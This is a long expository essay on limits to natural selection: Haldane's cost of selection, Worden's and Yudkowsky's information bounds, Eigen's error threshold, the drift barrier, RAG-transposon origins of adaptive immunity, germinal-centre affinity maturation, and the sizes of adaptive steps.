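Haldane's "The Cost of Natural Selection" (1957) makes the best-known argument about the pace of evolution. It uses the example of the peppered moth, whose dark form spread in woods blackened by smoke. Birds could halve the frequency of the more conspicuous form in a single day. If ten other independent traits had been under equally strong selection at the same time, only one in 1,024 of the original type would have survived, and the species would presumably have died out. It could well have survived if selection on those traits had been spread over different centuries.

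To turn this into a general limit, Haldane counted the deaths needed to replace one variant of a gene with another. He called a death selective if it would not have happened had every individual carried the better variant. Offspring that never exist because of reduced fertility count in the same way. In a haploid population, let p be the frequency of the better variant and s its advantage. A fraction 1 − p of the population lacks the variant, so selective deaths in one generation amount to s(1 − p) of the population. Over the same generation, p rises by about s × p × (1 − p). Dividing deaths by progress gives a cost of 1/p for each unit of frequency gained. Adding up these costs from the starting frequency p₀ to fixation gives

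D = ∫ dp/p = −ln(p₀).

The advantage s cancels out because a weaker advantage causes fewer selective deaths per generation but takes proportionately more generations to spread. If the variant starts at one in 10,000, D is 9.2, so total selective deaths are 9.2 times the population size. D is 4.6 if the variant starts at 1%, and 13.8 if it starts at one in a million. D is usually higher in organisms with two copies of each gene, and it can reach about 100 when the new variant is recessive. Haldane took 30 as a representative figure.

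If a species replaces one gene variant every n generations on average, selection has to cause deaths equal to about 30/n of the population each generation. Haldane thought 10% was a plausible long-term figure, which gives one replacement every 300 generations. At one every 43 generations, the species would have only half the reproductive capacity it would have after selection had finished. At one every 7.5 generations, it would have about 2% of that capacity, which he thought hardly compatible with survival.

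At one replacement per 300 generations, two species that differ in 1,000 genes need at least 300,000 generations to diverge. Haldane found this consistent with a fossil-based estimate that a new mammal species takes about 500,000 years to evolve. He also thought this rate helped explain why the vertebrate eye evolved slowly. Even at this rate, there is enough time for an eye to evolve. If each of Nilsson and Pelger's 1,829 steps required one replacement, the series would take about 550,000 generations. If only a tenth of the species' replacements affected the eye, it would take 5.5 million.

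Selecting several variants together might be quicker than selecting them one at a time, but it would require just as many deaths. Haldane imagined a bacterial population with three useful variants, each present in one cell in 10,000. About one cell in 10^12 would have all three. The number of deaths required is proportional to −ln of the starting frequency, and −ln(10^−12) is three times −ln(10^−4), the figure for a single variant.

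To get the figure of 300 generations, Haldane assumed that a change in the environment makes previously harmful variants useful, so they start out rare but already present. He also treated genes as independent and selection on each as fairly weak. He estimated the 10% from little data and expected his conclusions to need "drastic revision".

### Revisions to Haldane's limit

Kimura later used Haldane's limit to argue that most changes in proteins are neutral. Proteins seemed to have changed too quickly for selection to have driven every change, and neutral changes need no selective deaths. Matheson, Exposito-Alonso and Masel (2025), in *Substitution load revisited*, point out that recent work attributes a large share of protein changes to adaptation. If so, something must be wrong with the limit.

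One flaw is the standard of comparison. Haldane measured the population against an ideal individual with every favourable variant that was still spreading. When many variants are spreading at once, no such individual is likely to exist. The mathematician Warren Ewens instead compared the average individual with the best one likely to be alive. With one replacement every n generations, fitness has a standard deviation of about √(s/n), and the fittest individual in a population of a million is about 4.9 standard deviations above average. Keeping Haldane's 10% gives

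4.9 × √(s/n) = 0.1.

For s = 0.01, n is about 24 generations instead of 300. The mathematician William Feller raised a different objection, that the cost may be much lower than Haldane calculated because Haldane neglected changes in population size. Kimura and Crow discuss this objection in *Natural selection and gene substitution*.

Masatoshi Nei and Joseph Felsenstein separately derived a version of the limit that doesn't need an ideal individual. Suppose that each adult in a haploid population leaves k offspring that escape every cause of death unrelated to their genes. Only the surplus above one per adult can die selectively without shrinking the population. The shortest possible average interval between replacements is then

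n = −ln(p₀)/ln(k).

If p₀ is one in 10,000, n is 97 generations when k = 1.1, which corresponds to Haldane's 10%, and 13 when k = 2. The pace therefore depends heavily on how many surplus offspring selection can act on.

Matheson and colleagues made the first direct estimate of that share, using data on 517 genotypes of thale cress, a small weed, grown under eight combinations of location, water supply and crowding. Selective deaths made up between 8.5% and 95% of all deaths, depending on the conditions. In nature, more plants would die for reasons unrelated to their genes than in these experimental plots. Species that produce fewer offspring may also have far fewer to spare. Matheson and colleagues found no general formula for a speed limit when selection acts at more than one stage of life, because a death at one stage can make room for survivors at another. Selection still requires surplus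 offspring, but one replacement per 300 generations is no longer a credible limit for species in general.

### One bit per generation

In 1995 Robert Worden expressed a similar limit in bits, which he restates and defends in *A Speed Limit for Evolution* (Worden, 2022). He measures information in an organism's observable traits instead of its DNA. If half the members of one species have blue eyes and half have brown, while all members of another have blue eyes, the second species has one more bit of information in its eye color. Halving the spread of body weights around the same average also adds one bit.

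Suppose that each couple has b offspring and two survive to replace their parents. Without sex or new mutations, selection can at most multiply the frequency of a type by b/2 in one generation, which gives a limit of

log₂(b/2) bits per generation.

Four offspring per couple allow one bit, and 16 allow three. The limit applies to the whole species, so all of its traits share it. Worden argued that over the long run it also holds for species that reproduce sexually.

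This is closely related to Haldane's cost. A variant that rises from frequency p₀ to fixation adds −ln(p₀) nats of information, which equals D for a haploid species. Each nat therefore requires as many selective deaths as there are individuals in the population. At Haldane's rate of 10% per generation, the species gains 0.1 nats, or about 0.14 bits, each generation.

Worden's own example is even slower, averaging 0.03 bits per generation. He considers a new sense organ that requires 40 bits and raises fitness by 20%. The probability of getting all 40 bits right by chance is about one in 10^12, so he divides the change into ten stages of four bits, each worth a 2% advantage. One individual in 16 would have the first stage by chance, and its type would take roughly 130 generations to make up half the population. Ten stages therefore take 1,300 generations. The example assumes the stages happen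 one after another, and the total would be shorter if selection could work on several at the same time.

Worden also applies the limit to the brain. If improvements to the brain account for a tenth of a bit per generation, then 100 million generations of animal evolution could have supplied at most about 10 million bits of brain design, which leaves room for a complicated brain. But the human brain has expanded mainly over the past two million years, less than 1% of that history. He concludes that it must contain very little new design and that language relies largely on abilities other primates already had.

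Worden accepts that his proof is not rigorous. In 1999 the physicist David MacKay published a model in which a sexual population gains around √G bits per generation, where G is the size of the genome in bits. For 10^8 bits, that is 10,000 bits per generation. Worden objects that MacKay's model unrealistically adds up the effects of different genes, when real fitness is more like a product of them. This objection is weak if each gene contributes a small independent percentage, because MacKay let the fitter half of each generation survive, and multiplying such effects ranks individuals in much the same order as adding them. The objection is stronger where parts work only in combination, as they do in some proteins and organs.

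### Yudkowsky's 25 megabytes

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky used Worden's limit on how fast selection can work to derive a limit on how much it can build. In *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound* (2007), he argued that selection has to keep removing copying errors from every useful part of the genome, and that as the useful part grows, this eventually takes all the selection a species can sustain.

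His argument relies on a rule known as "one mutation, one death". A mutation that kills its carrier disappears at once, while one that adds only a one-in-10,000 chance of dying may spread to 10,000 individuals before it kills one of them. In the long run, each new harmful mutation leads to about one death whether its effect is large or small, so an unimportant stretch of DNA takes as much selection to preserve as an important one.

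Yudkowsky estimated selection in mammals at about one bit per generation and copying errors at about one per 100 million DNA letters. By this reasoning, selection can maintain about 100 million useful letters, which hold 25 megabytes at two bits each. The human genome has about three billion letters, or 750 megabytes, so nearly all of it would have to be junk. He suggested that the ancestors of mammals had reached the limit hundreds of millions of years ago and that evolution had since replaced old complexity with new instead of adding to the total.

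Yudkowsky then wrote a simulation to check the argument, but it didn't give the expected result. In the simulation, each pair of parents had four children, and the better half survived. Another programmer, Wei Dai, rewrote the simulation and found that the amount of information that selection could maintain scaled with the inverse square of the mutation rate. Yudkowsky added a warning to the post and advised readers not to cite the calculation.

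*Speed Limit and Complexity Bound For Evolution*, a later summary by Yudkowsky and other contributors, explains the error in the original argument. Each mutation may take one death to remove, but one death can remove many mutations. For example, suppose individuals carry 10,000 harmful mutations on average. If the mutations are independent, the number per individual has a standard deviation of about √10,000, or 100. Removing the worse half of the population lowers the average by about 80, so selection can cancel out about 80 new mutations per individual in each generation, where the original argument allowed about one.

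In a genome with G useful letters and an error rate of u per letter, about uG new errors arise each generation, and this kind of selection can remove roughly √G. The two balance when G is about 1/u², whereas Yudkowsky's original limit was about 1/u. If u is one in 100 million, 1/u² is 10^16 letters, millions of times the size of the human genome. This result depends on sex, which keeps reshuffling the mutations so that offspring differ in how many they carry.

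The simulation used perfect selection, whereas in nature many healthy individuals die by accident, so it doesn't prove that a real species could maintain such a large genome. Yudkowsky kept the broader view that evolution has some limit on speed and complexity. He pointed out that humans have only about 25,000 protein-coding genes, which would fit easily into 25 megabytes. This is consistent with his bound but doesn't show that the argument behind it is sound, because a low gene count could have other causes.

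Another weakness is that the traditional theory of harmful mutations compares every individual with one that has none. *Mutational Load and the Functional Fraction of the Human Genome* argues that no such human would exist. In *E. coli*, by contrast, about 90% of a population might be free of harmful mutations if each mutation reduced fitness by 0.1%. The theory may therefore suit many microbes but not humans. Later theorems, including those of Hledík and colleagues, also loosen the simple bounds on how much information selection can gain and keep.

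### Eigen's error threshold

Copying errors can also directly limit the final level. The German chemist Manfred Eigen derived the best-known limit of this kind in 1971. In his model, a sequence of L sites, such as an RNA molecule, reproduces by copying itself, and each site has a chance u of a copying error. The best sequence makes σ copies for every copy that any other sequence makes.

The chance that a copy of the best sequence contains no errors is (1 − u)^L, or approximately e^(−uL). Each generation therefore multiplies its numbers, relative to its competitors, by σe^(−uL). If this is less than one, the best sequence dwindles until almost none of the population has it. It can persist only if

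L < ln(σ)/u.

With one error per 1,000 sites and a tenfold advantage, the limit is 2.3/0.001, or 2,300 sites. At 2,000 sites the best sequence still gains on its competitors because 10 × e^(−2) is 1.35. At 3,000 sites the figure is 0.5, so the best sequence's share halves each generation. Increasing the advantage to a hundredfold only doubles the maximum length, but copying ten times as accurately multiplies it by ten.

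Weak selection makes the limit much stricter. If σ is 1 + s and s is small, ln(σ) is about s, so the maximum length is about s/u. A 1% advantage at the same error rate can maintain only about ten sites. More generations don't help above the maximum length, because the population loses the best sequence even if it starts with it.

The phrase programs have the same limit. One program from the previous section copied a 23-letter line ten times per round and kept the best copy. With a 1% chance of error per letter, about eight of the ten copies of a finished line would be perfect. At 20%, the chance of even one perfect copy would be only about 6%, so the program would almost always lose the finished line in the next round. The threshold is an error rate of about 10%, close to ln(10)/23.

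Eigen's simplest model assumes that all sequences with errors are equally bad. This makes selection unusually ineffective, because a sequence with two errors has no advantage over one with 20. If each site instead contributes its own small advantage s, then in a very large population the right letter stays common wherever s is well above the error rate u, no matter how long the sequence is. In humans u is about 10^−8, so an advantage of one in 100,000 would be a thousand times larger. But in a population of 10,000, such an advantage is too small to overcome drift.

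### The drift barrier

The textbook chapter *Evolutionary Population Genetics* (2021) argues that many features of cells are better explained by the limits on selection than by an all-powerful natural selection. One such limit is the drift barrier, which lies where the selective advantage s of an improvement is about 1/N. It affects traits that are already so good that further improvements barely increase fitness.

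An enzyme is a protein that speeds up a chemical reaction. Making it faster helps a cell a lot while that reaction is a bottleneck, but helps little once other reactions become the bottleneck. In a simple model of this, fitness is a/(1 + a) of its maximum, where a is the enzyme's activity divided by the activity that gives half the maximum fitness. A further 1% increase in activity then gives an advantage of about s = 0.01/(1 + a).

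| Enzyme activity (a) | Share of maximum fitness | Value of a further 1% increase (s) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0.005 |
| 10 | 91% | 0.0009 |
| 100 | 99% | 0.0001 |
| 1,000 | 99.9% | 0.00001 |

In a population of 10,000, s falls to 1/N when activity reaches about 100. In a population of a million, selection could raise activity to about 10,000. That enzyme would be a hundred times as active, but the organism would be only about 1% fitter. An organ or molecule can therefore stop improving far short of what is physically possible and still contribute nearly as much to survival as it ever could.

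Progress stops because harmful mutations begin to spread too. By Kimura's formula, a mutation with advantage s is about e^(2Ns) times as likely to fix as one with an equal disadvantage. At s = 1/N this ratio is 7.4, so if small harmful mutations arise 7.4 times as often as matching improvements, the two cancel out there. If they arise 100 times as often, the two cancel out at s = 2.3/N, so even a large excess of harmful mutations raises the threshold only slightly.

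Hartl, Dykhuizen and Dean (1985) developed this argument for enzymes. They concluded that natural selection can create the conditions for neutral evolution by improving an enzyme until further changes hardly affect fitness. They also listed cases that complicate the theory, including changing environments, enzymes with several functions and enzymes with a sharply defined best level of activity. If the environment changes, a reaction may become a bottleneck again, and selection can then resume improving the enzyme.

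### Evidence from enzymes

An enzyme can't react with molecules faster than they reach it. When its raw material is scarce, this limits an enzyme's efficiency to 10^8 to 10^9 per molar per second, according to BioNumbers' *Enzymes for Which kcat/Km Is Close to the Diffusion-Controlled Limit*. Bar-Even, Noor and colleagues collected measurements for several thousand enzymes in *The moderately efficient enzyme* (2011) and found an average efficiency of about 10^5, at least a thousand times below the limit. The average enzyme converts about ten molecules per second when it has plenty of raw material. *How far can you go?*, a recent review, also describes enzymes near the limit as rare.

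A drift barrier would produce this pattern, but other processes could too. *Synthetic biology for the directed evolution of protein biocatalysts* attributes it mainly to a lack of need, because making an enzyme faster brings too little advantage once the enzyme no longer controls the speed of the overall process. This is the same diminishing return, and on its own it doesn't show that drift determines where improvement stops. The drift-barrier explanation also predicts that similar enzymes should be better in species with larger populations, if the species need them equally.

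*Modeling genome-wide enzyme evolution predicts strong epistasis underlying catalytic turnover rates* provides some support for the barrier. In this computer model, physical limits keep a few reactions slow, which is enough to make successive improvements elsewhere bring less and less benefit, until s approaches 1/N. The model was built to explain why enzymes in central energy metabolism are faster than those in more specialised pathways, even though both have had plenty of time to improve.

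A slow enzyme may also be useful. The bacterium that causes tuberculosis has an unusually slow version of an enzyme called chorismate mutase. *Evolving the naturally compromised chorismate mutase from Mycobacterium tuberculosis to top performance* describes how researchers greatly improved it in the laboratory, so physical limits do not explain its slowness. The natural enzyme works with a partner protein that responds to the products of the pathway. A mutation that impaired this control also made chorismate mutase more active, which suggests that the bacterium gives up some speed for control.

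Some enzymes may not have reached their final efficiency. *Harnessing Generative AI to Decode Enzyme Catalysis and Evolution for Enhanced Engineering* reports that protein sequences to which an AI model assigns a higher probability also tend to be more active, and interprets this as a sign that many enzymes are still improving. If so, their low efficiency partly reflects the pace of evolution. Bar-Even and colleagues' measurements can't show whether enzymes have stopped improving, because they record only how efficient enzymes are now.

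### Evidence from mutation rates

The geneticist Michael Lynch has applied the drift barrier to the mutation rate. Most mutations that affect fitness are harmful, so selection should generally favour more accurate copying of DNA. But each improvement in accuracy prevents fewer mutations than the last, and eventually the benefit is too small for selection to overcome drift.

Sex weakens this selection further, because in later generations most of the extra mutations end up in individuals without the variant that caused them. Suppose a gene variant causes one extra harmful mutation per 100 offspring, and each mutation reduces fitness by 1%. According to *The Evolutionary Interplay of Somatic and Germline Mutation Rates*, Lynch estimated that the disadvantage of such a variant about equals the harm from a single generation of extra mutations, here 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001. Drift could easily fix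 this variant in a population of 10,000, but selection would almost certainly remove it from a population of a million.

Species with larger populations should therefore have lower mutation rates. *What sets the mutation rate of a cell type in an animal species?* reports that mutation rates per DNA letter are 100 to 1,000 times lower in single-celled organisms with very large populations than in vertebrates. *Evolution of the Insertion-Deletion Mutation Rate Across the Tree of Life* (Sung, Ackerman and colleagues, 2016) found the same relationship for mutations that insert or delete DNA, using direct measurements from 14 species.

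These comparisons are suggestive, but species with large populations also tend to differ from vertebrates in body size, lifespan and other traits. The Atlantic herring has a large population and an unusually low mutation rate, as the theory predicts, but *Moderate nucleotide diversity in the Atlantic herring* notes that its low body temperature could also reduce the rate. *Population size interacts with reproductive longevity to shape the germline mutation rate* adds the length of a species' reproductive life as a factor. Among vertebrates alone, population sizes vary less, and it is unclear whether they explain the differences in mutation rate.

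*The rate and molecular spectrum of mutation are selectively maintained in yeast* raises a more direct objection by comparing observed mutation rates with estimates of the drift barrier. Every species examined had a rate well above its barrier, from roughly 100 times in fruit flies to about 2,000 times in *E. coli* and over 3,000 times in yeast. The estimates depend on uncertain quantities such as past population sizes, but an error of several thousandfold seems unlikely. One alternative explanation is that accurate copying takes energy and time, so selection stops favouring greater accuracy before the mutation rate falls to the drift barrier. Another is that a somewhat higher mutation rate helps a population adapt.

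Laboratory experiments confirm that mutation rates can change quickly in either direction. In *Rapid evolution of mutation rate and spectrum*, some asexual populations that had lost a DNA repair system evolved lower mutation rates without regaining it. This could happen whether drift or the drawbacks of more accurate copying normally set the mutation rate, so the experiments don't show which explanation is right.

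## The view that large steps and ready-made parts do much of the work

Darwin and Fisher treated mutation mainly as a source of small random differences whose fate selection determines. Some biologists think the supply of mutations itself explains much of what evolution builds. *Constructive neutral evolution* (Stoltzfus, 2012) contrasts the classical view, in which only selection gives evolution a direction, with models in which every change takes two steps. A mutation introduces a new variant, and the variant then either spreads or dies out.

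In such models, the first step can matter as much as the second. Suppose one mutation has an advantage of 1% and another only 0.2%, but the weaker one arises ten times as often. A new mutation's chance of establishing itself is about twice its advantage, so the weaker mutation is twice as likely to be the next to take over, even though selection favours the other five times as strongly. This only holds while evolution depends on new mutations. If both variants are already common, they compete directly and the better one usually wins.

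Some mutations are also very large. A single event can copy a whole gene or insert thousands of DNA letters, and the inserted piece may already do something useful. Koonin (2007), in *The Biological Big Bang model for the major transitions in evolution*, takes this idea furthest. He points out that major groups, such as the main types of animal, seem to appear suddenly and fully formed, with no detectable intermediates. The usual explanation is that the intermediates existed only briefly and that later evolution erased the evidence. This is hard to settle for events so long ago. The vertebrate immune system is a better test because relatives of some of its parts still exist in other organisms.

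### How the immune system makes its receptors

White blood cells called B cells and T cells recognise germs with receptors on their surface. Antibodies are receptors that B cells release into the blood. An animal needs millions of different receptors, far more than it has genes, so it assembles receptor genes from pieces. In jawed vertebrates, which include sharks, bony fish and mammals, the pieces are called V, D and J segments. Each developing cell joins one of each at random (some receptor chains have no D segment). In humans, the gene for the larger of an antibody's two chains has about 40 V, 25 D and 6 J segments, which gives about 6,000 possible combinations.

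Two proteins, RAG1 and RAG2, work together to cut the DNA. *Transposable element-derived sequences in vertebrate development* explains that they cut at signal sequences beside each segment, and that the cell then joins the chosen segments. This process is called V(D)J recombination. The joining is imprecise, and an enzyme called TdT adds random letters at the joints. Six random letters have 4,096 possible sequences, so the joints contribute more variety than the choice of segments.

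### Where the cutting enzymes came from

A transposon is a piece of DNA that can move around the genome. The cut-and-paste kind carries a gene for an enzyme called a transposase, which recognises a matching pair of sequences at the transposon's ends, cuts the transposon out and inserts it elsewhere. RAG also cuts at paired signal sequences. According to *Functional regulation of an ancestral RAG transposon ProtoRAG*, biologists proposed in the late 1970s that V(D)J recombination came from a transposon.

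Direct evidence took decades to find. In 2005, *RAG1 Core and V(D)J Recombination Signal Sequences Were Derived from Transib Transposons* traced the cutting part of RAG1 and the signal sequences to a known family of transposons. But those transposons make only one protein, which left RAG2 unexplained. In *Discovery of an Active RAG Transposon Illuminates the Origins of V(D)J Recombination*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2016) reported that lancelets, small fish-like sea animals related to vertebrates, have a transposon containing relatives of both RAG1 and RAG2. They named it ProtoRAG and showed that it can still cut DNA at its own end sequences, insert itself elsewhere and reseal DNA.

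Tao, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *The RAG key to vertebrate adaptive immunity*, searched more than 680,000 genomes and found relatives of RAG1 or RAG2 in 173 species, including a single-celled alga. The alga's version has moved recently, since one laboratory strain has a copy at a position in the genome where another strain has none. They concluded from the family tree of these proteins that the transposon descends from a bacterial one and gained its RAG2-like gene early in the history of cells with nuclei. If so, RAG's ancestors had been cutting DNA for around a billion years before any animal used them to make receptors.

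### What one event could supply

*The Structure of Vertebrate Antigen Receptor Repertoires* (Boehm and Giorgetti, 2026) sets out the usual account, in which a transposon landed in the gene for a cell-surface receptor and split it into a V-like and a J-like piece. When the transposon cut itself out, the cell rejoined the pieces and the gene worked again, sometimes with a small scar where the transposon had been. These scars made receptors differ slightly from cell to cell. Later duplications of the pieces increased the number of possible combinations.

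The insertion brought a working cutting enzyme and its signal sequences to a receptor gene in a single mutation, so it could not have happened gradually. This is the strongest example of a ready-made part in the evolution of a complex organ system. But a large change to DNA does not necessarily bring a large advantage. Boehm and Giorgetti think the first receptors varied little, because there were few pieces to combine. A cell that could produce a handful of slightly different receptors may have given the animal only a small benefit.

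The rest of the system had to change much more. A transposase that keeps inserting DNA into new places is dangerous, so the enzyme had to lose most of that ability while remaining good at cutting. *Transposon molecular domestication and the evolution of the RAG recombinase* compared ProtoRAG's structure with RAG's and identified several amino acids and larger regions whose gain or loss contributed to this change. An acidic stretch of RAG2 also suppresses insertion. *Insights into RAG Evolution* reports this stretch in transposons from invertebrates, although biologists had thought it was specific to jawed vertebrates. Part of the loss of insertion ability therefore happened before vertebrates began using the enzyme.

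Random receptors also create a new danger, because some will attack the animal's own tissues. Mammals destroy many of the cells that carry such receptors, and other cells suppress those that escape. *Histocompatibility in Botryllus schlosseri and the origins of adaptive immunity* discusses how the insertion of a transposon could have started a system that depends on this kind of screening. Boehm and Giorgetti propose that early receptors varied too little to do much harm, which left time for better screening to evolve before TdT and extra gene segments increased the variety. They also think some screening may have existed before jawed and jawless vertebrates separated. Nobody knows how long this period lasted. *Guardian of the Genome* notes that the system's appearance is called the "Big Bang" because it seems to have taken a relatively short time. In evolution, a short time can still be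 millions of generations. The same source mentions two duplications of the entire genome as another likely source of spare genes.

### The second immune system

Lampreys and hagfish, the living jawless vertebrates, evolved a comparable system without RAG. Their receptors, discovered in 2004, consist of repeated units rich in the amino acid leucine and are structurally unlike antibodies. The genes for these receptors are incomplete, and as a cell develops, it copies the missing pieces from a large stock of nearby sequences, with the help of enzymes that chemically alter DNA. Velthuijzen, Fontenla-Iglesias and Rast (2026), in *Perspective*, count six such genes in the sea lamprey, one for the receptors of cells resembling B cells and five for those of cells resembling T cells.

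An immune system of this kind therefore did not depend on the arrival of one particular transposon. Something in the lives of early vertebrates must have favoured variable receptors strongly enough, or for long enough, that two lineages evolved them from different materials. However, both lineages started with working parts. Boehm and Giorgetti trace the lamprey receptors to a gene resembling one for a protein on blood platelets, and they suggest that variable receptors began to evolve in each lineage when a mutation broke a receptor gene apart.

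Ready-made parts also have an evolutionary history. A transposon that cuts and inserts itself more efficiently leaves more copies, so selection can improve its enzyme over many generations even if the host doesn't benefit. Vertebrates didn't have to evolve a cutting enzyme because the insertion gave them one that earlier cumulative selection had produced. Large steps of this kind do explain how an organ can appear much faster than its complexity would suggest.

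### Evolution within weeks

The immune system also runs an evolutionary process. After an infection or vaccination, B cells gather and compete to survive in clusters called germinal centres. In one part of the cluster, they divide and mutate their antibody genes. In another, they collect pieces of the germ and show them to T cells. Cells that bind the germ more tightly tend to collect more of it and get more help from the T cells, which prompts them to go back and divide again. Immunologists use the term "affinity maturation" for the resulting improvement in binding.

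The antibody genes in B cells gain about one mutation per 1,000 DNA letters per cell generation, according to the usual estimate given in *Transient silencing of hypermutation preserves B cell affinity during clonal bursting* (Pae, Schwan and colleagues, 2025). *Secondary mechanisms of diversification in the human antibody repertoire* puts this at about a million times the rate in other genes. The parts of the antibody genes that matter most for binding have about 700 letters, so each new cell gains about 0.7 mutations on average. In Pae and colleagues' mice, B cells divided 3.9 times in three days. At that pace they would divide about 20 times between day 5 and day 20 after immunisation. If they divide twice per round, as *Quantitative modeling of the effect of antigen dosage on B-cell affinity distributions* assumes, that makes about ten rounds of mutation and selection.

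DeWitt, Vora and colleagues (2025), in *Replaying germinal center evolution on a quantified affinity landscape*, measured what these rounds achieve by running evolution from the same starting antibody 119 times. They engineered mice whose germinal centres all began with B cells carrying that antibody, and immunised them with the chicken protein it binds. Separately, they tested nearly all of the 4,161 possible single-amino-acid changes to the antibody. Only 3.6% of the changes at least doubled the strength of binding, while 36% at least halved either the binding or the amount of antibody on the cell surface. The best single change improved binding about eightfold.

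In 117 of the 119 germinal centres, the median cell bound more tightly than the original cell. The average gain was about sevenfold on day 15 and tenfold on day 20. When DeWitt and colleagues simulated the same family trees with mutation but no selection for binding, the median cell bound about five times more weakly than the original by day 20. In a separate 70-day experiment, they predicted gains of more than 10,000-fold for some cells by adding up the effects of individual mutations. Such predictions matched direct measurements well up to about 300-fold, but they could not check larger ones. In the model they fitted to the data, selection stops favouring tighter binding at around 1,000-fold, so the highest predictions may be too high, or selection may continue to favour tighter binding beyond that point.

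DeWitt and colleagues call this selection "weak but consistent", by which they mean that chance has a large influence on which individual cells multiply, but the average advantage of a better antibody is very large. Ralph, Bakis and colleagues (2025), in *Inference of germinal center evolutionary dynamics via simulation-based deep learning*, used the same 119 germinal centres to estimate how binding affects the rate of cell division. The rate roughly tripled with each of two successive tenfold improvements in binding. By that estimate, a cell that binds twice as tightly as its neighbours divides about 39% faster. Nilsson and Pelger assumed an advantage of only about 1% for an animal whose eye was one standard deviation better than average. Affinity maturation therefore shows how much cumulative selection can do in a few rounds when the advantage is large, but it is not evidence that weak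 selection can do as much.

### What mutation makes available

The same experiment is good evidence that the supply of mutations matters. How often a mutation appeared in the germinal centres correlated much more strongly with how easily it arises (a rank correlation of 0.67, where 1 would be a perfect match) than with its effect on binding (0.22). Selection mostly changed how far mutations deviated from this pattern, making helpful ones more common than expected from their mutation rates alone and harmful ones rarer.

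Many good changes never appeared. Sixty-four of the available improvements needed two DNA letters to change in the same codon, the group of three letters that specifies an amino acid, and only 1.8% of the 8,744 cells had any of these improvements. A particular change to one letter happens about once in 3,000 copies, so two particular changes happen together about once in nine million, and a germinal centre has only about 2,000 cells at a time. The two changes can also happen one after the other, but then the cell has to survive with only the first. Strong selection and more time did not make up for the missing variation, and even after 70 days the best cells had reached their high affinities by combining changes that arise easily.

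The results give less support to the idea that sudden leaps drive progress. In some germinal centres, the descendants of a single B cell take over within days, in what is called a clonal burst. DeWitt and colleagues found large bursts in 13 of the 119 germinal centres. The founding cells ranked, on average, only around the 65th percentile for binding, though they should have been exceptionally good if bursts were the main source of improvement. Germinal centres with large bursts also did not end up with better antibodies than the others. However, the researchers studied only one antibody, which already bound fairly well at the start. *Activation and maturation of antigen-specific B cells in nonectopic lung infiltrates* describes an immune response to a different substance, in which more than a third of germinal centre B cells in the lymph node had a well-known mutation that by itself improves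 binding about tenfold.

Clonal bursts also illustrate the danger of copying errors, because cells divide several times during a burst without any selection for binding. Pae and colleagues calculated that at the usual mutation rate, only about 18 of the 1,024 cells produced by ten divisions would keep the founder's sequence in the antibody's heavy chain, the larger of its two chains. But in the 12 bursts they examined, about a third of the cells still had it. They also forced B cells to divide rapidly and found that mutation stopped for about two days and then resumed. The immune system apparently keeps the mutation rate high when selection can remove the failures and lowers it when selection is absent.

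### How large the steps should be

In Fisher's geometric model, the chance that a mutation of size r improves an organism with n features is

P = 1 − Φ(x), where x = r√n/d.

Here d is again twice the distance to the best design, and Φ(x) is the chance that a value drawn from a standard normal distribution is below x. *Model genotype–phenotype mappings and the algorithmic structure of evolution* points out that Fisher didn't discuss how likely mutations of different sizes are to occur.

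Kimura later took into account that small improvements can be lost to drift. If a mutation's advantage is proportional to its size, so is its chance of surviving. The chance that a mutation both helps and survives is then proportional to x × (1 − Φ(x)), where x is the mutation's scaled size and 1 − Φ(x) is the chance that it helps. This product is highest at an intermediate size.

| Scaled mutation size (x) | Chance of being an improvement | Chance of improving and surviving, relative to the best size |
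|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 49.6% | 3% |
| 0.1 | 46% | 27% |
| 0.75 | 23% | 100% |
| 1 | 16% | 93% |
| 2 | 2.3% | 27% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 2% |

The best mutation size is still a small fraction of the distance that remains to the best design. For an organism with 100 features, x = 0.75 corresponds to a mutation about 15% as long as that distance. With 10,000 features, it is 1.5%. Kimura's correction undermines the idea that evolution proceeds mainly by the smallest possible steps, but it does not support the idea that a complex organ could appear in one step.

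In the 1990s, the evolutionary geneticist H. Allen Orr extended the calculation from a single step to a series. The best size for the next mutation shrinks as a population gets closer to the best design. Populations therefore typically take a few relatively large steps followed by many smaller ones, and the step sizes are roughly exponentially distributed. For example, if every step closed a tenth of the remaining gap, the first ten steps would cover 65% of the original distance and the next ten only 23%.

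Orr reached a similar pattern without Fisher's geometry, and *Evolutionary Dynamics Do Not Motivate a Single-Mutant Theory of Human Language* explains his reasoning. A population that has long been under selection is already fitter than nearly all of its possible mutants, so any improvement has to come from the extreme upper end of the distribution of mutants. For most ordinary distributions, the advantages of these mutants follow an exponential curve. If new beneficial mutations have an average advantage of m, those that become established have an average advantage of 2m, because a mutation's chance of survival rises with its advantage. Even so, only about one in 2,000 of the established mutations would have an advantage greater than 10m. The paper uses Orr's distribution to argue against the idea that a single mutation gave humans the central ability behind language.

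These results apply to a target that stays still. In *Fisher's Geometric Model with a Moving Optimum*, Matuszewski, Hermisson and Kopp (2014) studied a target that moves gradually, as it might when the climate warms. They found that the sizes of successful steps depend mainly on how fast the target moves compared with how fast the population can adapt. If the target moves slowly enough, the population stays close to it, so a large step would overshoot.

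Experiments broadly agree with Orr. In *The Properties of Adaptive Walks in Evolving Populations of Fungus*, Schoustra, Bataillon and colleagues (2009) followed populations through successive improvements and attributed most of the adaptation to a few mutations. In DeWitt and colleagues' mice, B cells needed only three or four helpful changes to reach the top level of binding by day 20. *Evolutionary stalling and a limit on the power of natural selection* reports an experiment with bacteria descended from six founders, whose protein-making machinery had defects of varying severity. Populations from the three founders with more severe defects gained an average of 0.8 to 2.0 mutations in that machinery, while populations from the three with milder defects gained none. This fits the prediction that a system far from its best design has more large improvements available, although the experiment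 counted mutations and did not test Orr's distribution of sizes.

### Complexity that selection did not favour

Large and small steps both normally spread because they help. The theory of constructive neutral evolution, which Stoltzfus named in 1999, describes how organisms can also become more complex without any improvement. *Constructive Neutral Evolution 20 Years Later* (Muñoz-Gómez, Bilolikar and colleagues, 2021) uses duplicated genes as an example. Suppose a mutation copies a gene that does two jobs. The organism doesn't need the spare copy, but while it exists, either copy can lose one of its jobs without harming the organism. Drift may then fix a mutation that stops the first copy from doing one job, and later another that stops the second copy from doing the other. The organism now needs both genes to do what one did before, and selection removes any individual that loses either.

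The process is hard to reverse because many more mutations can break a gene than repair it. If 100 possible mutations would disable a gene's function and only one would restore it, losses will arise 100 times as often as repairs. Small populations are especially prone to this process because drift can fix even a slightly harmful extra part in them.

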